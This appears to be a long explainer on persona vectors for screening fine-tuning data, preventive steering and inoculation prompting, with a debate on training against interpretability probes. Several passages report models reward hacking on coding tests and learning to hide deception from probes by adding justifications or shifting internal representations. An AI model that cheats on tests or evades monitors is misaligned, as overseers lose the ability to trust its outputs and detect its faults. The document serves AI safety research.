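The dataset's score is (3.6 + 0.6 − 1.2) / 3 = 1.0. The villain's speech has the highest projection onto the vector of the three targets, but training on it would change little because the model would have written a similar speech anyway. The medical advice has a lower projection but differs much more from what the model would have written. The subtraction also removes most of the prompt's own contribution, since a prompt about crime raises both projections.

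*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal reason for this baseline. It starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. It takes the projection onto a persona vector as the behaviour of interest, then simplifies the calculation until it becomes projection difference. One simplification ignores the curvature of the loss. Another assumes that a push on the activations for one prompt carries over unchanged to every other prompt. The last uses the difference between the target's activations and those of the model's own response in place of the gradient, which shows how the activations would have to move to make the target more likely.

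The assumption that the effect carries over to other prompts is a strong one, because emergent misalignment spreads unevenly beyond the training prompts. Projection difference estimates how strongly an example pushes the model on that example's prompt, but not how far the effect spreads to others.

### What the baseline costs

Generating the model's own responses takes most of the computing time because it happens token by token. When Kowal and colleagues timed the scoring of 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 seconds, while a simpler version that projects only the target response took 57 seconds. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting a demanding preliminary calculation.

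At those rates, a million examples would take about 39 hours with the baseline and 16 without. The work is easy to split across machines, but larger models and longer responses would require more compute. A developer who only wants to compare whole datasets can score a random sample from each. Scoring extra traits takes almost no additional compute once the activations exist, because the developer can project the same activations onto any number of vectors.

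### Anthropic's test on real conversations

Anthropic first applied the score to the datasets it had built to induce bad traits. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* reports that there were eight of these datasets and that those with higher scores produced larger increases in the trait. Anthropic then tested the score on real conversations, which were a harder test.

The researchers used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of conversations between people and language models. For each trait, they selected samples with high projection differences, samples with low ones and a random set, then fine-tuned models on each subset. Models trained on the high-difference samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, while models trained on the low-difference samples typically showed less.

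The researchers also tested whether the projection difference adds anything to having a language model read the conversations and pick out the bad ones. They had a language model remove the samples that openly displayed the trait, then repeated the test on the rest. The pattern held, so the projection difference contains information that this filter missed.

Some of the samples flagged by the persona vector method did not look harmful to people either. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, perhaps because a roleplaying model goes along with whatever the user wants. Answers to underspecified questions promoted hallucination, possibly because a model that doesn't ask for missing details has to make some of them up.

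This test compares the extremes of a very large dataset, which is a favourable setting. It shows that high-scoring data can induce a trait, but developers want to know whether removing that data prevents the trait. It may not, because the remaining data might still cause it.

Kowal's team ranked the examples in four datasets, each half good and half bad data, then removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. This generally made the model much less "evil". Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% could make it more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1% to roughly 10%.

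Projection difference did better than influence functions on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resemble the questions in the evil test. It was less reliable on wrong answers to maths problems, where the version without the baseline sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness, because few human reviewers would expect wrong maths to make a model malicious. The full influence calculation with a persona vector did best on all four datasets, but it was about as slow as ordinary influence functions.

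The team also tried a less artificial dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, which contains human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training Qwen2-7B's base model on all of it raised a conversation benchmark score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The version without the baseline gave the best result. When trained on only the 5% of examples that this version ranked safest, the model still scored 67 on the benchmark, and its evil score was 0.8. The baseline may have helped little here because a base model doesn't yet answer like an assistant. The gain in safety was also small in absolute terms, since even the unfiltered data did little damage.

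### Language-model judges, classifiers and toxic features

Language-model judges and safety classifiers work well when the harm is explicit. In *Knowingly Wrong*, the classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge flagged 76% to 99% of overtly bad medical and financial advice. But in datasets that taught Qwen3.6-27B a single false fact about current events, Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples and the GPT-4o judge at most 1.2%. Nothing in those examples looks harmful, yet some of the datasets made the model broadly misaligned.

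Datasets of false facts had higher projections than matched true ones on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the projections did not distinguish the more harmful false datasets from the less harmful ones. The researchers made two false datasets for each of 12 facts. For one, they instructed the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, although both had similar projections on all eight persona vectors.

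Among models trained on the first kind, misalignment was highest where the model still represented the true fact internally after learning to state the false one (a correlation of 0.96). A developer can't measure that until after training. The comparison used matched true datasets as its baseline, so it did not exactly test projection difference, but it is still good evidence that a persona vector can detect a fault in the data without showing how much misalignment the data will cause.

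The vectors were more useful when the amount of falsehood varied. The same researchers sorted wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports into five levels of wrongness. Projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors rose with the level, and so did misalignment, which went from 4% to over 60% for maths.

According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) instead filter fine-tuning data by how close its SAE features are to toxic ones. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Data without any toxic content could therefore strengthen a toxic feature by strengthening a harmless one that points partly the same way. Such a filter might catch examples that a judge would miss, but it requires an SAE for the model and a list of toxic features.

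### Filtering preference data

Preference training needs no generated baseline, because each pair contains a preferred and a rejected response, and the developer can subtract one from the other. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used this method to investigate a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. After preference training, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

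Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, took 150 prompts that a model refused before preference training but complied with afterwards. It averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two responses to get a direction representing this change. It then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the two responses in each pair matched that direction. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, with no loss on tests of maths, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in maths.

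Scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a GPT-5-mini judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses. The two more expensive methods worked better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs, but worse when it removed more. The $30 doesn't include building the direction, which required a model that already misbehaved. A developer can therefore use the method to repair a dataset for the next training run, but not to catch the problem before the first run.

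Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried Goodfire's method on a different fault, and it failed. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions, then told it that its correct answers were wrong. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect.

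The problem was spread across the dataset. For about half the pairs, OLMo's developers had used Qwen3-32B to write the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. The larger model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half with the labels reversed, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Yet the responses contained no obvious examples of giving in, and a judge found slightly less agreement with users in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

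Knowing which models had written the data helped in both OLMo cases. Goodfire achieved its largest reduction, 84%, by removing everything written by the four worst of the 20 contributing models. Blank's team recommends choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the two sides of a pair. Measuring the models that write the data may therefore work where scoring individual examples doesn't.

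In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to find groups of features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. They don't choose any trait in advance, so the method could catch faults that nobody has named. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 3's preference data, these differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the features changed after training (R² = 0.9). The figure was 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. These results are impressive, but the team checked the predictions on prompts from the same dataset, so they don't show that the method can predict misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, which detecting emergent misalignment requires.

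The search found problems a developer could easily have missed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes preferred responses that accepted a jailbreak because it was set in a fictional world, and a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas and kill the fish in a pond. After training, the model was also more likely to invent web links on sensitive topics and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire could only partly remove these two faults.

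Reinforcement learning poses another difficulty because the model writes its responses during training. At the start of a run, each response it learns from is its own, so the projection difference would be about zero. A developer could instead compare high-reward responses with low-reward ones, much as with preference pairs. Goodfire plans to extend its method to reinforcement learning, but the published tests don't seem to go beyond preference data.

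### What to do with the flagged examples

Some high-scoring examples are harmless. The pairs Goodfire ranked highest for compliance with harmful requests included crude stories about Shrek and a poem mocking a public figure's looks. These pairs teach the model to comply where it might have refused, but few people would call them dangerous. Subtracting the model's own response should remove some false alarms about fiction, though not when the target is much darker than what the model would have written. Even text full of villains may do little harm, since human-written documents of this kind did not reliably cause misalignment in Vetter's experiments.

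Removing such examples could make a model worse at writing fiction, which the tests in Goodfire's filtering experiment didn't measure. A developer can limit this harm by using the score to decide which examples to review. At the prices Goodfire reports, having a judge read only the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs would cost about $40. Adding the $30 for scoring brings the total to about $70, roughly a seventh of the cost of having the judge read everything.

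Removing individual tokens keeps more of the data. It worked well in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments on formatting habits such as bold text and emoji, but was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which are spread over a whole response.

Persona vectors also require the developer to define each trait narrowly enough. Goodfire's general tests showed almost no overall change in sycophancy after training on OLMo 3's preference data, while Blank's team found that the same data more than doubled how often a related Llama-based model gave in to pushback. The results probably differ because the tests measured different things. Blank's team cite evidence that flattery and unwarranted agreement have separate directions in a model's activations, so a developer who screens data with a flattery vector could approve a dataset that teaches the model to abandon correct answers.

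## Preventive steering: supplying the trait during training so the model does not learn it

Preventive steering keeps the training data and tries to change what the model learns from it. The developer adds the unwanted trait's persona vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, then stops adding it after training. Screening removes data instead, which is little help if the fault is present throughout the dataset or if the flagged examples also teach something useful.

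At a chosen layer, a short piece of code called a hook replaces each token's activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the persona vector and *α* is the steering coefficient. The vector stays fixed while training updates the weights. After training, the developer removes the hook, and the model goes back to using *h*.

Preventive steering moves a model's activations towards a trait such as "evil" during fine-tuning so that the model does not learn the trait. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training answers more probable. If those answers are evil, one way to do this is to change the weights so that the activations move towards "evil". When steering has already moved the activations in that direction, the weights need to change less.

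### A worked example

Suppose that a dataset of evil answers calls for the activations to move 4 units along the "evil" vector. Without a hook, the weights learn all 4. If the hook supplies 3, the weights learn only 1, and 1 remains after the developer removes the hook. The same arithmetic gives predictions for other cases:

| Training data | Units the data call for | Units the hook supplies | Units the weights learn and keep |
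|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Evil answers | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Evil answers | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Harmless answers | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Evil answers | 4 | −3 | 7 |

A hook that adds too much of the evil vector should overcorrect, leaving the model less evil than before training. On harmless data any hook should overcorrect, because the weights have to cancel the added vector before the model can produce harmless answers. Making a model 3 units less evil would be fine, but the same shift along a vector for, say, overconfidence might leave a model unwilling to commit to an answer. If a developer instead subtracts the vector during training (last row), the weights should compensate by learning more of the trait, and the model should end up more evil than with no hook.

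This arithmetic treats a trait as a single number and assumes that the weights supply exactly what is missing. In experiments, these predictions have been more accurate about the direction of a change in the trait than about its size.

### What the hook does to training

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 evil answers with the "evil" vector added at one layer. They then removed the vector and had a judge model rate how evil the trained model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

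| Coefficient during training | Evil score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 1.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

When the model was trained on a milder set of evil answers, steering with a coefficient of 2 cut its evil score from 34.3 to 1.3. With a random vector of the same length, the model kept 98% of the evil score it would have had without steering. The protection therefore depends on the vector's direction, not on disturbing the model in general.

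To see why preventive steering works, the researchers measured how the gradient would move the activations before any training took place. The cosine similarity between that movement and the "evil" vector was 0.0122 without the steering hook and −0.0214 with the hook at a coefficient of 2. Both values are small because the gradient has thousands of dimensions, but the change of sign means that with the hook in place, training on evil answers pushed the model away from evil.

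The finished model overcorrected, as expected from the arithmetic. With the vector removed, its activations projected 7.0 units lower onto the "evil" vector than the original model's, while ordinary training on the same data raised the projection by 5.7. Grant and colleagues also trained an already evil model further on evil answers, and it ended up 61 points less evil with the hook than without it.

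However, this model scored 33.3 for evil even though it projects lower onto the "evil" vector than the original model, which almost never gave evil answers. Training on the data must have made it more evil in a way that the vector, at that layer, doesn't capture.

Anthropic's explanation, that the hook relieves pressure on the weights, also seems incomplete. If the hook helped produce evil answers, adding it should lower the loss on them. It did so only up to a coefficient of about 1, with the lowest loss at 0.75. At a coefficient of 2, the loss was higher than with no hook (3.97 against 3.70) and about as high as with a random vector, yet protection kept improving as the coefficient rose.

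A line of calculus connects the loss to the gradient. Because the hook adds *αv* at every token, the slope of the loss as *α* increases is

d*L*/d*α* = Σ ∇*L* · *v*

where the sum runs over the tokens and ∇*L* is the gradient at each one. The loss stops falling at the strength where this sum changes sign, which is where training stops pushing the activations towards the trait and starts pushing them away. In terms of the worked example, a coefficient of about 0.75 supplies what the data call for at the start of training. Beyond that, the hook supplies too much and the weights push back. At the strengths that protect well, then, much of the protection seems to come from this pushing back, and relief of pressure can't be the whole story.

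Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without a hook. When they forced its component along the "evil" vector to point away from evil, the model scored 0.5 for evil after one pass through the evil data, compared with 90.0 normally. When they only deleted the component, the model still scored 89.6, evidently because it could learn to be evil by other routes. Forcing the component towards evil on harmless data raised the score to 97.7, but also made the answers much less coherent.

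Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the case in the last row of the table. They subtracted a direction taken from the answers of misaligned models while training all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with it in the 7B model, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model. The rate rose in all three training runs at each size, and random directions did not raise it.

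They also added a misalignment direction while training all the weights of the 32B model on insecure code. In this setup the data hardly causes broad misalignment, and 0.50% of answers were misaligned with or without the added direction. This is some evidence that supplying misalignment during training does not teach it to the model.

In Nadaf's experiment, removing a persona subspace throughout fine-tuning eliminated misalignment, because the intervention deleted whatever the weights wrote to that subspace. Subtracting a fixed amount along a direction leaves the model able to use it, so training can offset the subtraction by increasing the weights' output along that direction.

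### Where the protection is weak

Results vary considerably between traits and models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a steering coefficient of 2 reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Qwen3-4B, preventive steering almost eliminated talking like a pirate (95.2 to 2.5) but barely reduced hallucination (99.2 to 98.5). In Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model still scored 55.8 for evil.

The gradient measurement can predict some of these failures. In Qwen3-4B, the hallucination data already pushed activations away from the hallucination vector without the hook, so the hook had nothing to reverse. The measurement also correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would give some protection against sycophancy (94.1 to 59.2 at a coefficient of 5), while the sycophancy vector would do little against evil (91.7 to 81.4). It failed for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where the hook reversed the gradient but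 protection was still weak. A developer could use the measurement to rule out an unpromising vector before training, but would still have to test the finished model.

The hook can also stop the model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, as a stand-in for something harmless that the same data might teach. Ordinary training produced text that was 99.4% capitals. A coefficient of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and coefficients of 3 or more protected almost completely against evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. This is a serious limitation, since developers usually keep suspect data because it teaches something else.

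Most of the remaining evil in the protected model disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training, so a test with an unfamiliar prompt would overstate the protection. Dubiński's models likewise misbehaved mainly on prompts that resembled their training data. A developer should therefore test with the training format too.

### Learning new facts

Preventive steering is more attractive for data that are useful but have a side effect. In September 2025, two of the persona vectors researchers tried it when teaching a model new facts. A model has no grounds for a true statement about an event after its training cutoff, just as it has none for an invented statement. Training on the new facts might therefore teach it to assert things it doesn't know.

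The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each as 20 short conversations, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from about 6% to 93%. The starting accuracy was above zero because a model can guess some recent events from earlier ones. Hallucination also increased, as the researchers had expected.

The researchers then compared two ways of returning the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. Subtracting the vector at inference time required a coefficient of 2.0 and left accuracy on the new facts at 37%. Preventive steering required a coefficient of 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventive steering did not.

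Preventive steering lowered the score by 14 points, about a sixth of what the model had learned, although the researchers describe its side effects as minor. The loss from inference-time steering was nearly two-thirds. The smaller loss may reflect a real conflict between preventing the trait and learning new facts, since a vector for stating things without grounds probably covers part of what a model needs to state a fact it has only just learned.

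In the same follow-up, the researchers tested steering on harmless data, where the worked example predicts overcorrection. They trained the model on correct medical answers and on its own earlier answers, which should teach it nothing new. The evil score was already near zero and stayed there. Sycophancy and hallucination scores started above zero, and steering lowered both to about zero, as predicted. MMLU scores barely changed, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether such a model has become too reluctant to agree with a user who is right, or to offer an uncertain answer when one would be useful.

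Anthropic's original announcement reported "little-to-no degradation" on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One reader objected that a chart for the "evil" dataset seemed to show otherwise. The reader estimated that at a steering coefficient of 1.0, the evil score fell from about 90 to about 50, while MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to about 50%.

In the comments on Anthropic's summary of the work, another reader asked about steering during training on normal data, and one of the researchers replied with figures. With the "evil" vector at a coefficient of 3.0 and correct medical answers as the training data, MMLU was 72.3%, versus 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4% before fine-tuning. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering. These figures are encouraging for harmless data, but they don't resolve the objection about the "evil" chart. The later MMLU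 results don't resolve it either, because they come from other datasets.

### A safety audit

MMLU measures knowledge, so a model's score can stay the same while its other behavior changes. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues tested whether preventive steering affects a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. They trained three models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy, adding the matching vector at one layer with coefficients from 0 to 3.

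They used three safety tests. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, StrongREJECT scores how far a model complies with them, and the third test was a set of unsafe prompts from XSTest. The table gives the HarmBench results and the trait scores. Without steering, the trait scores after fine-tuning were between 89% and 100%.

| Model and vector | HarmBench success, no steering (%) | HarmBench success, coefficient 3 (%) | Trait score, coefficient 3 (%) |
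|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

Steering with the hallucination vector cut successful attacks by 39 to 85 points, but the models still hallucinated most of the time. Most of the change in safety came at coefficients of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series.

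Part of the explanation is that the hallucination data did a lot of damage to begin with. Without steering, HarmBench attacks succeeded 61% of the time against the Llama model trained on hallucination data, compared with 8% against the one trained on sycophancy data. Tang's team suggest that steering may mostly counteract this damage. The hallucination vector may include some general willingness to answer anything. If so, supplying the vector during training would also keep the model from learning that willingness.

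The improvement was smaller on XSTest, where compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25–30% in Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% in the 14B model, while compliance on the other two tests approached zero. The audit didn't report how the models responded to harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied by test. In Llama, HarmBench success rose by 3.7 points while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell by about two. In Qwen2.5-14B, StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61%, but XSTest compliance worsened from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise, but the drop with the hallucination vector is too large and consistent to dismiss as noise.

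In their audit, Tang's team found much weaker suppression of hallucination than the September 2025 follow-up did. They steered at one layer and used answers meant to teach hallucination, whereas the follow-up steered at every layer and used true facts. Grant and colleagues also steered at one layer on data of the first kind and got weak protection too. Because both the layers and the data differ, it is hard to say which matters more. Coefficients from the two set-ups also aren't comparable.

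### Steering within reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a hook can affect both what the model writes and what it learns from the result.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use this to do the reverse of preventive steering and teach a behaviour. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers at different steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for each answer is

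*r* = *r*₀ + *wβ*

where *r*₀ is the reward for a correct answer, *β* is the steering strength that produced the answer, and *w* sets how much the behaviour counts. The update then applies to the model without the hook. Since the hook is absent when the weights change, the weights have to learn to produce the steered answers unaided. In preventive steering the hook is present at that moment, so the weights have less to learn.

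This raised Qwen3-4B's score for how expert its explanations sounded from 26.3 to 64.3. The usual approach, adding a judge's score to the reward, reached only 30.6 because the model seldom produced an expert-sounding answer for the judge to reward. In a sycophancy test where the prompt pushed the model toward a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 64.2%. The researchers also applied one fixed vector to checkpoints from different stages of the run, and it kept shifting the answers as intended. This is evidence that a direction can remain effective during reinforcement learning, though the test involved a style of explanation, not a harmful trait.

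The comparison suggests a hazard in using preventive steering with reinforcement learning. If the steering hook were active while the model wrote its answers but not during the update, and the grader rewarded those answers, training would teach the trait. This mistake would be easy to make where writing and updating run on separate software. Even with the hook active in both steps, the model would write worse answers throughout the run, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether the grader gave them lower scores.

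### The "most forbidden technique"

Some AI safety researchers object to any training method that uses a model's internals. They hope to use interpretability to check whether a finished model is deceptive, and they worry that training on such signals will teach models to evade that check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes him and an earlier warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

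Suppose again that activations have two numbers and the malice direction is (0.6, 0.8). A malicious thought with the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5. A developer adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the projection. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less malicious, but it can also move the thought to (4, −3), which has the same length and a projection of 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. If later layers adapt to read malice from the new position, the model behaves as badly as before and the detector reads zero. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with a model that stores the concept of a cat somewhere else. It adds that waiting until after training to block a concept may not help, since the model could use related concepts that the detector missed.

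The loss in preventive steering depends only on how probable the training answers are, with no penalty for a high detector reading. *In (highly contingent!) defense* uses the term "interpretability-in-the-loop" for training in which an interpretability system feeds into the loss or reward. Adding a fixed vector does not meet that definition, so the objection does not apply to it.

Preventive steering can still accidentally make a persona vector unreliable as a detector. In Grant's experiment, the model trained with preventive steering projected lower onto the "evil" vector than the original model did, yet it scored 33.3 for evil. A developer who monitored the finished model with the vector used to train it would conclude that the model was safer than before any training. That reading is as misleading as if the model had an incentive to hide the trait, although it has none here. Developers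 should therefore rely on behavioural tests or on a direction found in some other way.

### The case for training on internals

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which names preventive steering among its inspirations, wants to go much further than a fixed vector. It argues that every dataset teaches things its creators didn't intend, and that developers now discover these only after training. For example, training on correct maths solutions written in pirate speech improves a model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. If interpretability tools could break each update into labelled parts, a developer could keep the maths improvement and discard the pirate speech.

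Goodfire has a commercial interest in this programme, but its essay openly reports what doesn't work. Training directly through a probe (a small detector that reads a concept from the activations) teaches the model to evade the probe. Deleting the unwanted part of the gradient also fails, because the model learns to express the concept another way. This agrees with Grant's result that deleting the "evil" component left the evil score at 89.6. Goodfire calls its alternative "not fighting backprop", after the algorithm that computes the gradient. On this view, preventive steering works because the model can fit its data without acquiring the trait, and Drake and Eberstadt's subtraction backfired because the model still needed what was subtracted to fit the data.

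Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it. If the model has another acceptable way to do the task, the intervention only has to make the bad way slightly harder than the good one. Preventing emergent misalignment is the easier case, since a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. Nanda also points out that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals.

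Nanda is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because they might teach the model not to represent the concept in any form that a probe can read. Training against a single frozen probe may defeat only that probe, so researchers could build a new one afterwards.

One critic replied that the objection was to selling these methods to frontier AI companies, which need interpretability tools that nobody has trained against, and not to the research itself. Nanda thought those companies were unlikely to adopt the methods soon, because changing their training systems would be a "massive pain". Another commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days' work.

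### What has been tested

Two experiments from February 2026 included a probe's output in the reinforcement learning reward. This is riskier than adding a fixed vector, because the model gets a higher reward when the probe's output is low. It is less direct than training through the probe, because the reward is a single number and the gradient carries no information about how changing the activations would change that number.

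In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B. They used labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to train one set of probes to find factual claims in the model's answers and estimate which were false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model could maintain, retract or correct it. A second set of probes graded the model's retractions and corrections, and those grades went into the reward.

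The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its activations alone. The reward also included a judge's scores for clarity and relevance, which made it harder to earn a high reward with strange text.

The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from improvements in the text that followed corrections inserted as the model wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Much of the gain therefore depends on running the probes alongside the trained model. However, Goodfire reports that the probes still detected hallucinations in the trained model, contrary to the objection.

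In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, a coding task where models naturally learn to cheat by hardcoding the expected test results. They penalized answers that triggered a deception probe. Some models stayed honest. Others wrote deceptive answers that the probe missed, typically by including a justification for the cheat. In a third group, the internal representations changed so that deceptive text no longer triggered the probe.

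That last change also happened without any penalty, as a side effect of reinforcement learning, so detectors may stop working even if they are left out of training. The penalty itself encouraged only the deceptive justifications. Training could produce honest models when the penalty was large enough and a strong constraint kept the model close to the original. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that such detectors are a workable training signal for tasks that invite cheating. Their results also show that models can learn concealment in a realistic setting, and that whether they do depends on training settings a developer would have to get right.

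As a safeguard, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Developers would guide training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and examine the model once before release with slower tools that need more. Goodfire describes this as hypothetical and says its main weakness is that many of the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one might also defeat others.

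## Other ways to prevent or undo the same shift

A developer can also limit these shifts without changing the model's activations, by rewording the training prompts or adding good data. Both methods are easier than extracting and testing a persona direction, so a direction is worth using only where it works better or does something these methods can't.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts so that they explicitly ask for the behaviour the developer doesn't want. For example, if some training answers cheat on coding tests, the developer adds an instruction to hard-code the solution to pass the tests, but leaves the answers unchanged. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model cheats much less than it would have after ordinary training.

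Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four supervised settings where the data taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. One dataset had maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn either to do the maths or to agree with the user. Inoculation reduced the bad habits with little loss of skill. Tan and colleagues proposed the method at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, with an added prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. The model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

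The proposed explanation, much like the one for preventive steering, is that training changes the weights less if the prompt already makes the model cheat. Wichers and colleagues regard preventive steering as a variant of inoculation that changes activations instead of prompts. They also found that prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour from the original model generally protected better. A developer can therefore compare prompts before training, though the correlation is noisy.

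Both methods require the developer to know which behaviour to prevent. In some of Wichers's experiments, inoculation also made models comply more often with harmful requests, and in some cases longer training weakened the protection.

### Prompting compared with steering

Grant and colleagues tested both methods on the same evil answers. For a fair comparison, they chose strengths at which the two methods interfered about equally with learning a harmless behavior, writing in capitals. They used a coefficient of 2 for steering, and for the prompt method they drew a prompt at random from a set of three for each example.

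| Measurement in Qwen2.5-7B | No protection | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training on strongly evil answers | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Evil score after training on milder answers | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Loss on the strongly evil answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Cosine similarity between the training push and the "evil" vector | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |
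| Change in projection after training | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |

The two methods protected about equally well but affected training differently. The prompts made the evil answers more probable, as the explanation predicts, and reduced the push towards evil almost to zero. Steering reversed the push and made an already evil model much less evil, while the prompts changed that model's score by only 0.7 points. On a moderately evil model, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points relative to unprotected training, while steering lowered it by 28.2.

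Inoculation doesn't seem to work by reducing the push along the "evil" vector. When Grant's team removed the part of the gradient along that vector in shorter runs, inoculation protected just as well (the evil score went from 1.2 to 1.1), but steering protected less (the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2).

The last row of the table shows that the projection and the evil score were both higher after inoculation than in the original model. So, at least in this experiment, a developer who also used the persona vector as a monitor would not have got the misleading reading that it gave after steering.

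Which method protects better depends on the model and trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. In Qwen3-4B, steering barely reduced hallucination, while inoculation lowered the score from 99.2 to 56.3. The number of prompts also matters. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 5.6 with single fixed prompts, 41.1 with a set of three, and 94.1 without protection. But in the evil experiment, a single prompt also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

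Researchers in the SPAR fellowship published a comparison in 2026 that was more favourable to steering. They used four kinds of task:

- Gemma 2B learned to solve greatest-common-divisor problems from data in which the user's proposed answer was always right. Steering left it less likely than inoculation did to accept wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy. This held for a vector built from prompts close to the task. A vector built from less closely related prompts did worse than inoculation.
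- Qwen3-32B learned from 6,000 trivia questions with obviously wrong answers. Both methods eliminated the measured misalignment.
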